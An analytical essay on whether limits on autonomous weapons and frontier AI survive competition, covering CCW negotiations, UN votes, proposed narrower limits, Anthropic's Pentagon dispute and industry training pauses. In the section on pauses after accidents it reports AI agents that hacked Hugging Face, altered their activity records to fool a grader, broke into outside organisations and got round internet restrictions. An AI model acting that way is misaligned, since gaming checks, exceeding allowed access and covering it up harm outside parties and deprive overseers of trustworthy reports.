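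The most useful element is a working definition of an autonomous weapon. Earlier drafts, such as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained on the last day of the talks, according to a United Nations transcript, that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose or main function. Users can pick a "specific group of targets" themselves, such as a particular formation, but if they give the weapon only a category of target and it finds the members, the weapon is autonomous. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

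A definition based on capability partly avoids the problem of the software switch. On the chair's reading, the elements apply whenever an army uses a drone that can choose its own targets, and nobody has to prove which mode it was in. But the definition doesn't prohibit the drones it covers, so investigators would still need to know what the operator did.

All the parties also accepted that complying with humanitarian law requires control and human judgment. That is a change for the United States, Russia and Israel. In 2025 all three opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. In March 2026 the United States refused "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

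They accepted the wording after removing much of what would have given it force. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats, with about ten legal experts in each delegation, spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors on the final day. The table lists the main losses, based on that article, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and Brazil's statement at the preparatory meeting.

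| Removed from the draft | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| Human review, before an attack, of targets that AI has identified | Required something close to a human in the loop |
| Predictability and reliability | Kept poorly tested weapons out of use |
| Traceability and explainability | Preserved evidence of how a weapon chose its target |
| A ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate or limit | Restricted long, unsupervised searches |
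| References to design and development | Applied the rules before a weapon reached the battlefield |

The loss of traceability also matters for verification, because recorders like Altmann and Sauer's "glass boxes" would be easier to introduce if states had already accepted a duty to keep such records.

Türkiye recorded its view that control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The rivals have therefore agreed that humans must exercise control while leaving each government free to say that it already does. Much the same ambiguity let nearly all states support "meaningful human control" in 2016.

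The fight over reviewing targets is only modest evidence for the objection's premise that rivals will delegate. A government that planned to let machines choose targets would certainly want the requirement to review them removed, but so might one that planned to keep a person in the loop, in case a prosecutor or an ally later used it against its officers. The American delegation gave a milder explanation for some of the gaps, saying that the group had run out of time on questions such as when to review modified weapons.

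### Two votes and a sleepless night

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how many governments support a rule when no single state can block it. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 166 votes for a December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. The October 2026 figures come from HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Agenda on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

| Vote | December 2024 | October 2026 |
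|---|---|---|
| In favour | 166 | 163 |
| Against | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Abstained | 15 | 9, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia |

The two resolutions had different wording, so small changes in the vote mean little. But the United States and Israel have joined the opponents, and their technology makes their acceptance of a rule important. Support is also lower for more specific proposals. By September 2026, only 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, had said they were ready to start negotiating on the basis of the experts' work.

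The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning because it objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, so delegates had to continue informally. Later in the week, Russia demanded changes to passages of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia obstructed the talks deliberately, whereas the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept.

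Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, and campaigners wanted them finished in a year. The United States suggested five years for a non-binding instrument. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can agree on treaties in 15 months, RBC-Ukraine reports. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

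On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without saying whether it would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called this a "concrete result". Activists quoted in an Associated Press report carried by WFTV called the mandate watered down. The agreement obliges the parties to work on an instrument rather than only hold more discussions. But they have to finish it by consensus, so Russia can block the result in 2028, as it could in 2026.

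Some governments that don't reject human control also opposed a binding treaty. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the arms-producing states that preferred a non-binding agreement. France also sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules, and had said in September that a mandate to negotiate was possible. These governments may distrust their rivals, want to protect their arms industries, or believe that existing law is enough, so their opposition to a treaty doesn't show that they plan to do everything it would forbid.

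China's position is also unclear. It abstained in October, and in November The Guardian counted it among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol. But Russia was already blocking the agreement, so China could be open to it with little risk of being bound. Its openness is therefore weak evidence that it would accept the rule.

### Ukraine's position

LB.ua, also citing The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or would accept one. Ukraine is fighting for survival against an army that has probably used fully autonomous drones, so if military competition makes a human control norm impossible, Ukraine should be among the norm's firmest opponents.

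This suggests that even a desperate government may consider a limit, but Ukraine risked little. Russia was almost certain to block the protocol. Even if Russia had allowed the protocol but not joined it, Article 7 of the CCW would have released Ukraine from its obligations towards Russia unless Russia accepted and applied the rules. Ukraine also depends on European governments, many of which wanted a protocol. Ukraine has already broken the promise on mines that it made in peacetime and came to regret.

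The Ukrainian defence ministry's rule against fully autonomous operation is better evidence than Ukraine's diplomacy that the country is willing to accept a limit, because the rule applied while Ukraine was fighting Russia. The diplomacy suggests at most that the government doesn't expect a well-designed protocol to make Ukraine lose the war.

### Three narrower limits

Rival states that reject a general rule might still accept a narrower one. A proposal is more promising if armies lose little by following it, if soldiers can tell what it forbids, and if the other side can detect violations. The ratings in the table are rough judgments.

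| Proposed limit | Military cost | Clarity | Chance of noticing violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Moderate, and high for an army short of infantry | Good | Low for one attack, moderate for many |
| Rules for encounters between autonomous craft | Low | Good | High |
| No first use of autonomous weapons | Low until one side breaks it | Poor unless the definition is precise | Low |

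#### Machines that target people

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording comes almost word for word from the mine ban treaty. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces and armed groups to get hold of them.

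An army could still send autonomous drones against tanks, radars and missile launchers, even if people were inside. It could also use terminal guidance against a soldier whom an operator had picked out. But it could no longer use drones to attack soldiers on foot where jamming prevents any contact with the drone. That would be a serious loss in Ukraine, where Russia often attacks with small groups of infantry, and it would matter even more to a defender trying to hold a long front with few soldiers.

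The line is clearer than "meaningful human control", although negotiators would have to settle difficult cases, such as a soldier on a motorcycle. Checking compliance is harder. Finding software that recognises people in a captured drone would not prove a violation, because widely available versions of the YOLO program do this by default and a drone also has to recognise people to avoid them. The instructions that turn recognition into an attack would be better evidence, if the drone's memory survived. A pattern of strikes on lone soldiers by drones without radios would also be better evidence, but it would take many attacks to establish.

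The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military objective, but a bus that carries troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. Suppose 20 tanks and 5,000 civilian vehicles use a road. If software recognises 95% of the tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 5,000 for a tank, it attacks 19 tanks and one civilian vehicle. In the earlier example, more than half of the drones hit the wrong target because trucks look much more like civilian vehicles. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an army may lose less from this restriction than it seems to, since the restriction mostly rules out the attacks that software is worst at.

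Negotiators included this restriction in a December 2025 draft but had dropped it by July 2026. The ban on targeting people wasn't in the July draft either. Any state that wants these limits will therefore have to persuade governments that have already had a chance to accept them.

#### Encounters at sea and in the air

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their warships and aircraft when they met at sea. Captains had to keep their distance, avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side, and give notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss incidents. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous craft in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security. Such an agreement could, for example, specify how close an unmanned vessel may come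 to a foreign ship and how it should signal its intentions.

States would give up little by accepting such rules, which apply mainly in peacetime, when neither side wants to start shooting. Each navy can also record the other's behaviour with its own radar and cameras, so it doesn't need to inspect software. It may not know whether a vessel came too close on purpose or because of a fault, but officers could try to find out at the regular meetings.

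The benefit could be large even if accidents are rare. If two fleets of autonomous craft meet 50 times a day, and in each meeting there is a one in 10,000 chance that one of them opens fire by mistake, there would be almost two such incidents a year on average. If greater distances cut the chance to one in 100,000, there would be one every five or six years. Keeping those distances would reduce the danger that worries Altmann and Sauer most, and the United States and China could do so without anyone else. If each prefers mutual restraint, as in a stag hunt, the meetings could also provide some of the reassurance they need.

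A stricter version would forbid autonomous craft from firing unless fired upon. It would be riskier to accept, because the side that shoots first may destroy much of the other's fleet. Neither version would keep a human in control once a war had started, so success at sea would be weak evidence that the wider norm could survive.

#### A promise not to go first

Under a no-first-use pledge, each state could build autonomous weapons and keep them in reserve, but would promise not to use them unless the enemy did first. Britain and Germany had this kind of arrangement for gas. A related idea came up in the CCW talks, where a draft discussed in January 2026 would have let states acquire prohibited autonomous weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, according to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Critics called this a loophole, and states could use it as a pretext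 for keeping a reserve.

The main difficulty is proving which side used autonomous weapons first. Kokhanovskyy dates a Ukrainian test to mid-2024, about a year before the Russian V2U attack that Bondar describes. Russia could therefore say that Ukraine's test had released it from any pledge, while Ukraine could reply that the test is unconfirmed and that it never adopted the system. Both could then use autonomous weapons and claim to be honoring their pledges.

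A pledge between the United States and China would start from a better position, since neither has used autonomous weapons against the other. They would have to exempt missile defence and other existing systems, or both would violate the pledge from the first day. They could also agree in advance on what counts as evidence of a violation, such as several captured drones that have detection software but no way to contact an operator. That would prevent some false accusations, but the pledge would still discourage a large opening attack more than it would discourage occasional secret use.

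### A treaty without the major powers

After the Geneva conference, the states that want binding rules could wait for 2028 or negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the mine ban did in 1996. A separate treaty could be clear and strict because Russia couldn't block it. Singapore argued against this at the preparatory meeting, saying a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

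Singapore is right about the danger of two drone swarms meeting in the Pacific, and a treaty among Austria, Brazil and Mexico would do nothing to reduce it. A separate treaty could do more to limit the spread of cheap drones to smaller wars, and it might create some stigma around autonomous weapons. But it would probably start with less support from states with important armies than the mine ban had. Britain, France, Germany and Japan all joined the mine ban but argued for a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The members closest to Russia might also leave as soon as they felt threatened, as they did with the mine ban.

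A weak agreement that includes the major powers still has uses. The United States has suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, which could reassure rivals a little even without inspections. A common definition would also make accusations easier to assess. But if governments formally agree that choosing a search area counts as human control, they will have approved much of what supporters of the norm want to prevent, and critics will find it harder to say that a state using a V2U drone has broken a shared expectation.

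Supporters could ask the major powers for encounter rules and a stronger promise on nuclear weapons, which would require those powers to give up little, while also negotiating a ban on targeting people among the states willing to accept it. A clause like Article 7 of the CCW would release members from the ban when they fought an outsider that didn't apply it, so Poland, for example, could join without disarming itself against Russia. But the ban wouldn't protect anyone's soldiers in such a war.

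India and South Africa warn that negotiations outside the CCW would produce competing sets of rules, and Russia calls such negotiations counterproductive. The warning would be more persuasive if the CCW were likely to produce a binding rule, but its parties last adopted a new protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. Waiting also makes the task harder, because if machine selection of targets is as common by 2028 as terminal guidance is now, negotiators will be asking armies to give up a weapon they already rely on.

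## AI developers that keep limits while competitors do not

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, face a choice similar to the one states face over autonomous weapons. A company can refuse some uses of its models, or develop them more slowly so that people can supervise the work, but it may then lose customers or its technical lead to competitors that do neither. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic kept one limit despite serious consequences, dropped another, and slowed the training of its models after a series of accidents that summer.

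### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. US policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" would have included them.

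Anthropic argued that lawmakers hadn't written surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous attacks, given how grave a mistake could be. Its objection to autonomous weapons therefore depended largely on the current technology, and better models could remove it. But the company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

The Pentagon's main argument was about who should make operational decisions. Its head, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. His under secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for exceptions. Michael also feared that the company could disable a model or change its behaviour during a war. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*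 (2026), an Anthropic executive had already questioned the use of Claude in one operation, which media reports in the court record identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the government's case without accusing Anthropic of bad faith. It argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk, whatever the supplier's intentions. That is a good reason for an army to change suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with such a change.

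On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He called its concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

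Competitors took the work. Elon Musk's company xAI quickly agreed to supply its model Grok without restrictions, according to the legal publication Lawfare. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the time of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater", but he is a competitor, so his description is weak evidence of what the layer does. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

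A limit that depends on suppliers refusing fails as soon as one capable supplier agrees. If the Pentagon had four other suitable suppliers and each independently had a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse was only 24%. Anthropic could keep its own models out of autonomous weapons but had little power to stop the Pentagon from building such weapons.

### Two courts and two laws

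Anthropic challenged one designation in San Francisco and the other in Washington. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the one challenged in San Francisco. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert national security systems, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public.

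Much of Lin's evidence came from the government's own conduct. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a contract, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work. It no longer disputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

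The other law, from 2018, refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under this law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. Katsas didn't doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

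He also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. In San Francisco, government lawyers repeatedly cited one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had the ordinary commercial version of Claude rather than the one made for national security work.

Henderson thought that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage listed beside it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her view that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

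Lin and Katsas also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it was punishing public criticism, in which case a company that kept the same limits quietly might have lost only its contract. Katsas thought it acted because Anthropic refused to accept a contract term. On his reading, the Pentagon can exclude a company from all Pentagon work, including work for other contractors, just for keeping a limit the Pentagon considers unacceptable.

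The dispute is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it meant (Frazier, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's injunction against the broader measures remains in force, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

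Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It accepted that risk, which counts against the premise that nobody will bear a loss to keep a limit. But the loss turned out to be survivable. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column in Hot Air, puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion when it went public. Poland left the mine ban because it feared invasion, and Anthropic faced no comparable threat.

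Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so the Pentagon could have broken the original contract without the company noticing. A model trained to refuse prohibited uses would enforce the limits without inspectors. But a commander doesn't want a weapon that may refuse in battle, and Katsas accepted the Pentagon's worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Training limits into the model is the most reliable way for a supplier to enforce human control, but it also gives a military customer the most reason to choose another supplier.

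### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how it will manage the risks of more capable models. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

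Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the change among the company's decisions that he found disappointing. Amodei replied with examples of decisions that had hurt the company, such as delaying Mythos, not selling to companies based in China, and clashing with the Pentagon. thezvi, who includes both the list and the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions hurt the company substantially but thinks that other considerations forced it to make several of them.

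The change is good evidence for the objection, because a company that believed in a limit stopped promising to keep it if competitors did not. It took effect on the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. Anthropic had the same leaders and professed values in both matters, so its character can't explain why it kept one limit and dropped the other, but the likely losses can. Refusing the Pentagon endangered part of its revenue, while if it had paused alone, it could have lost its position in the whole market. Britain and Germany likewise kept their promise about gas and broke the ones about submarines and bombing.

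The new policy is a little like the reservations that states attached to the Gas Protocol, since Anthropic's obligations now depend on what others do. But those reservations released a state only after an enemy or its ally had broken the rule, whereas a competitor can release Anthropic by catching up. A company with a six-month lead that pauses for six weeks loses about a quarter of its lead, while a company one month ahead falls behind. The duty to pause is therefore weakest in a close race, which is also when teams that know their rivals' strength take the most risks in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

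### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model on tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. Copies of the model, working as agents, communicated through a shared software repository and together hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find answers. They then altered their activity records to fool the automated grader, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

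OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training again, this time more broadly, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

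Neither company made its pauses conditional on the other's. Each paused because its own systems had misbehaved, which supports the argument that whoever builds a dangerous system has its own interest in controlling it. But the August pauses were partial and lasted only weeks, and both companies had accidents that summer, so neither gave up much relative to the other. A better test would be a long pause by one company while its competitors had no accidents.

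In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for AI progress slow enough for safety work to keep up. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), which opposes the plan, lists the plan's three steps as outside evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and eventually verifiable agreements with governments such as China's. Amodei preferred regulating all American frontier companies to relying on voluntary promises, because regulation would also bind "those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

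OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so Altman's promise is only weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a slower pace.

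On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). It's too early to tell whether competitors will do the same.

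Critics suspect that Anthropic would profit from a slower race. The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel because only established companies can afford heavy regulation. If the critics are right, the proposals don't show that Anthropic is willing to bear a loss, since a rule that slowed everyone could protect its lead. The six-week delay is better evidence because it applies only to Anthropic, though outsiders can't easily check whether the company would have been ready to start sooner.

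### Which lessons carry over

Most of these cases come from one company in one year, so they can illustrate how competition affects a limit but not how often limits survive it. The table compares the mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI | Does the lesson from weapons carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Dozens of states, plus armed groups | A few leading companies | Partly, since governments can regulate companies |
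| Detecting cheating | Hard from a single attack | Hard from outside the company | Mostly |
| Danger to whoever cuts oversight | Friendly fire and unwanted wars | Accidents that may harm everyone | Partly |
| Retaliation in kind | Possible with a reserve | Possible, but it adds to a shared danger | Weakly |
| Stigma | Limited by an unclear line | Limited by an even less clear line | Mostly |

The largest difference between companies and states is that companies have a government above them. Congress could require every American developer to keep the same safeguards, so none would have to fear losing to a domestic competitor that ignored them. No comparable authority can make Russia comply with a rule on weapons. But an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and a government can also use its power against a company's limits, as Anthropic found in February.

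Limits on AI, like limits on weapons, are hard to verify. A rival may be able to see a large data centre, but not whether anyone inside is supervising the models. Evaluators working inside the company could see this, but they would also learn trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman found a similar but more serious problem with arms inspections, which can reveal where a state is weak. Evaluators also have to be independent. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, and objects that other evaluators have ties to the company. In arms control, the rival usually sends its own inspectors, and competitors might reasonably distrust an evaluator that Anthropic pays.

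Fear of disaster may not restrain frontier AI developers as much as people worried about the technology often hope. Suppose two companies compete for profits worth 100. They split the profits equally if both keep oversight or both cut it, but if only one cuts it, that company gets 90. Each company that cuts oversight also has a chance r of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Being the only one to cut oversight then has an expected value of 90(1 − r), which is more profitable than the 50 from mutual restraint unless r is above about 44%. At r = 10%, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma even though cutting oversight endangers the company that does it. If their leaders count a disaster as a loss of 100 rather than as zero, because they might die in it, the threshold falls to about 21%, and above it the game can become a stag hunt.

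Fear of accidents gives AI developers less reason for restraint than it gives an army whose drones shoot its own soldiers. The army can avoid those accidents by keeping human control, whatever its enemy does. A careful AI company could still suffer from a competitor's disaster, so restraint protects it only partly. The harm so far has also fallen on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which gives developers less reason for caution than harm to themselves would.

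Retaliation has the same drawback. If one company cuts oversight at r = 10% and its competitor responds by doing the same, the first company's expected payoff falls from 81 to 40.5, but the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 19% for everyone, including people with no part in the race. As with states, retaliation also deters less if the contest will soon be over. Fines or lost customers would be safer punishments.

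Careless AI development would be harder to stigmatize than weapons that attack without a person's approval, because human oversight of development declines gradually. Anthropic says that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, and there is no obvious percentage at which the public would decide that the company had broken a rule. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would have to set that threshold. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government tried to stigmatize Anthropic, which had kept its limit, while xAI and OpenAI got the business.

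Some critics reject the comparison altogether. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, and argues that new risks usually look a lot like old ones. It accepts that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating, and that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. So its argument weakens the analogy with a weapon that escapes control more than it weakens the case for supervision. It still affects the calculation above, because a company that shares this view will set r close to zero and see little reason to slow down.

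The Pentagon's supporters object instead that officers who answer to the president are the humans in control, and that a company takes a decision away from them when it forbids a use of its model. They have a point about who should make the rule, since Anthropic isn't elected and can change its own policies, as it did with the pledge to pause. But an officer free to use any lawful weapon may still choose one that selects its own targets, and Anthropic refused to let its model be used for that.
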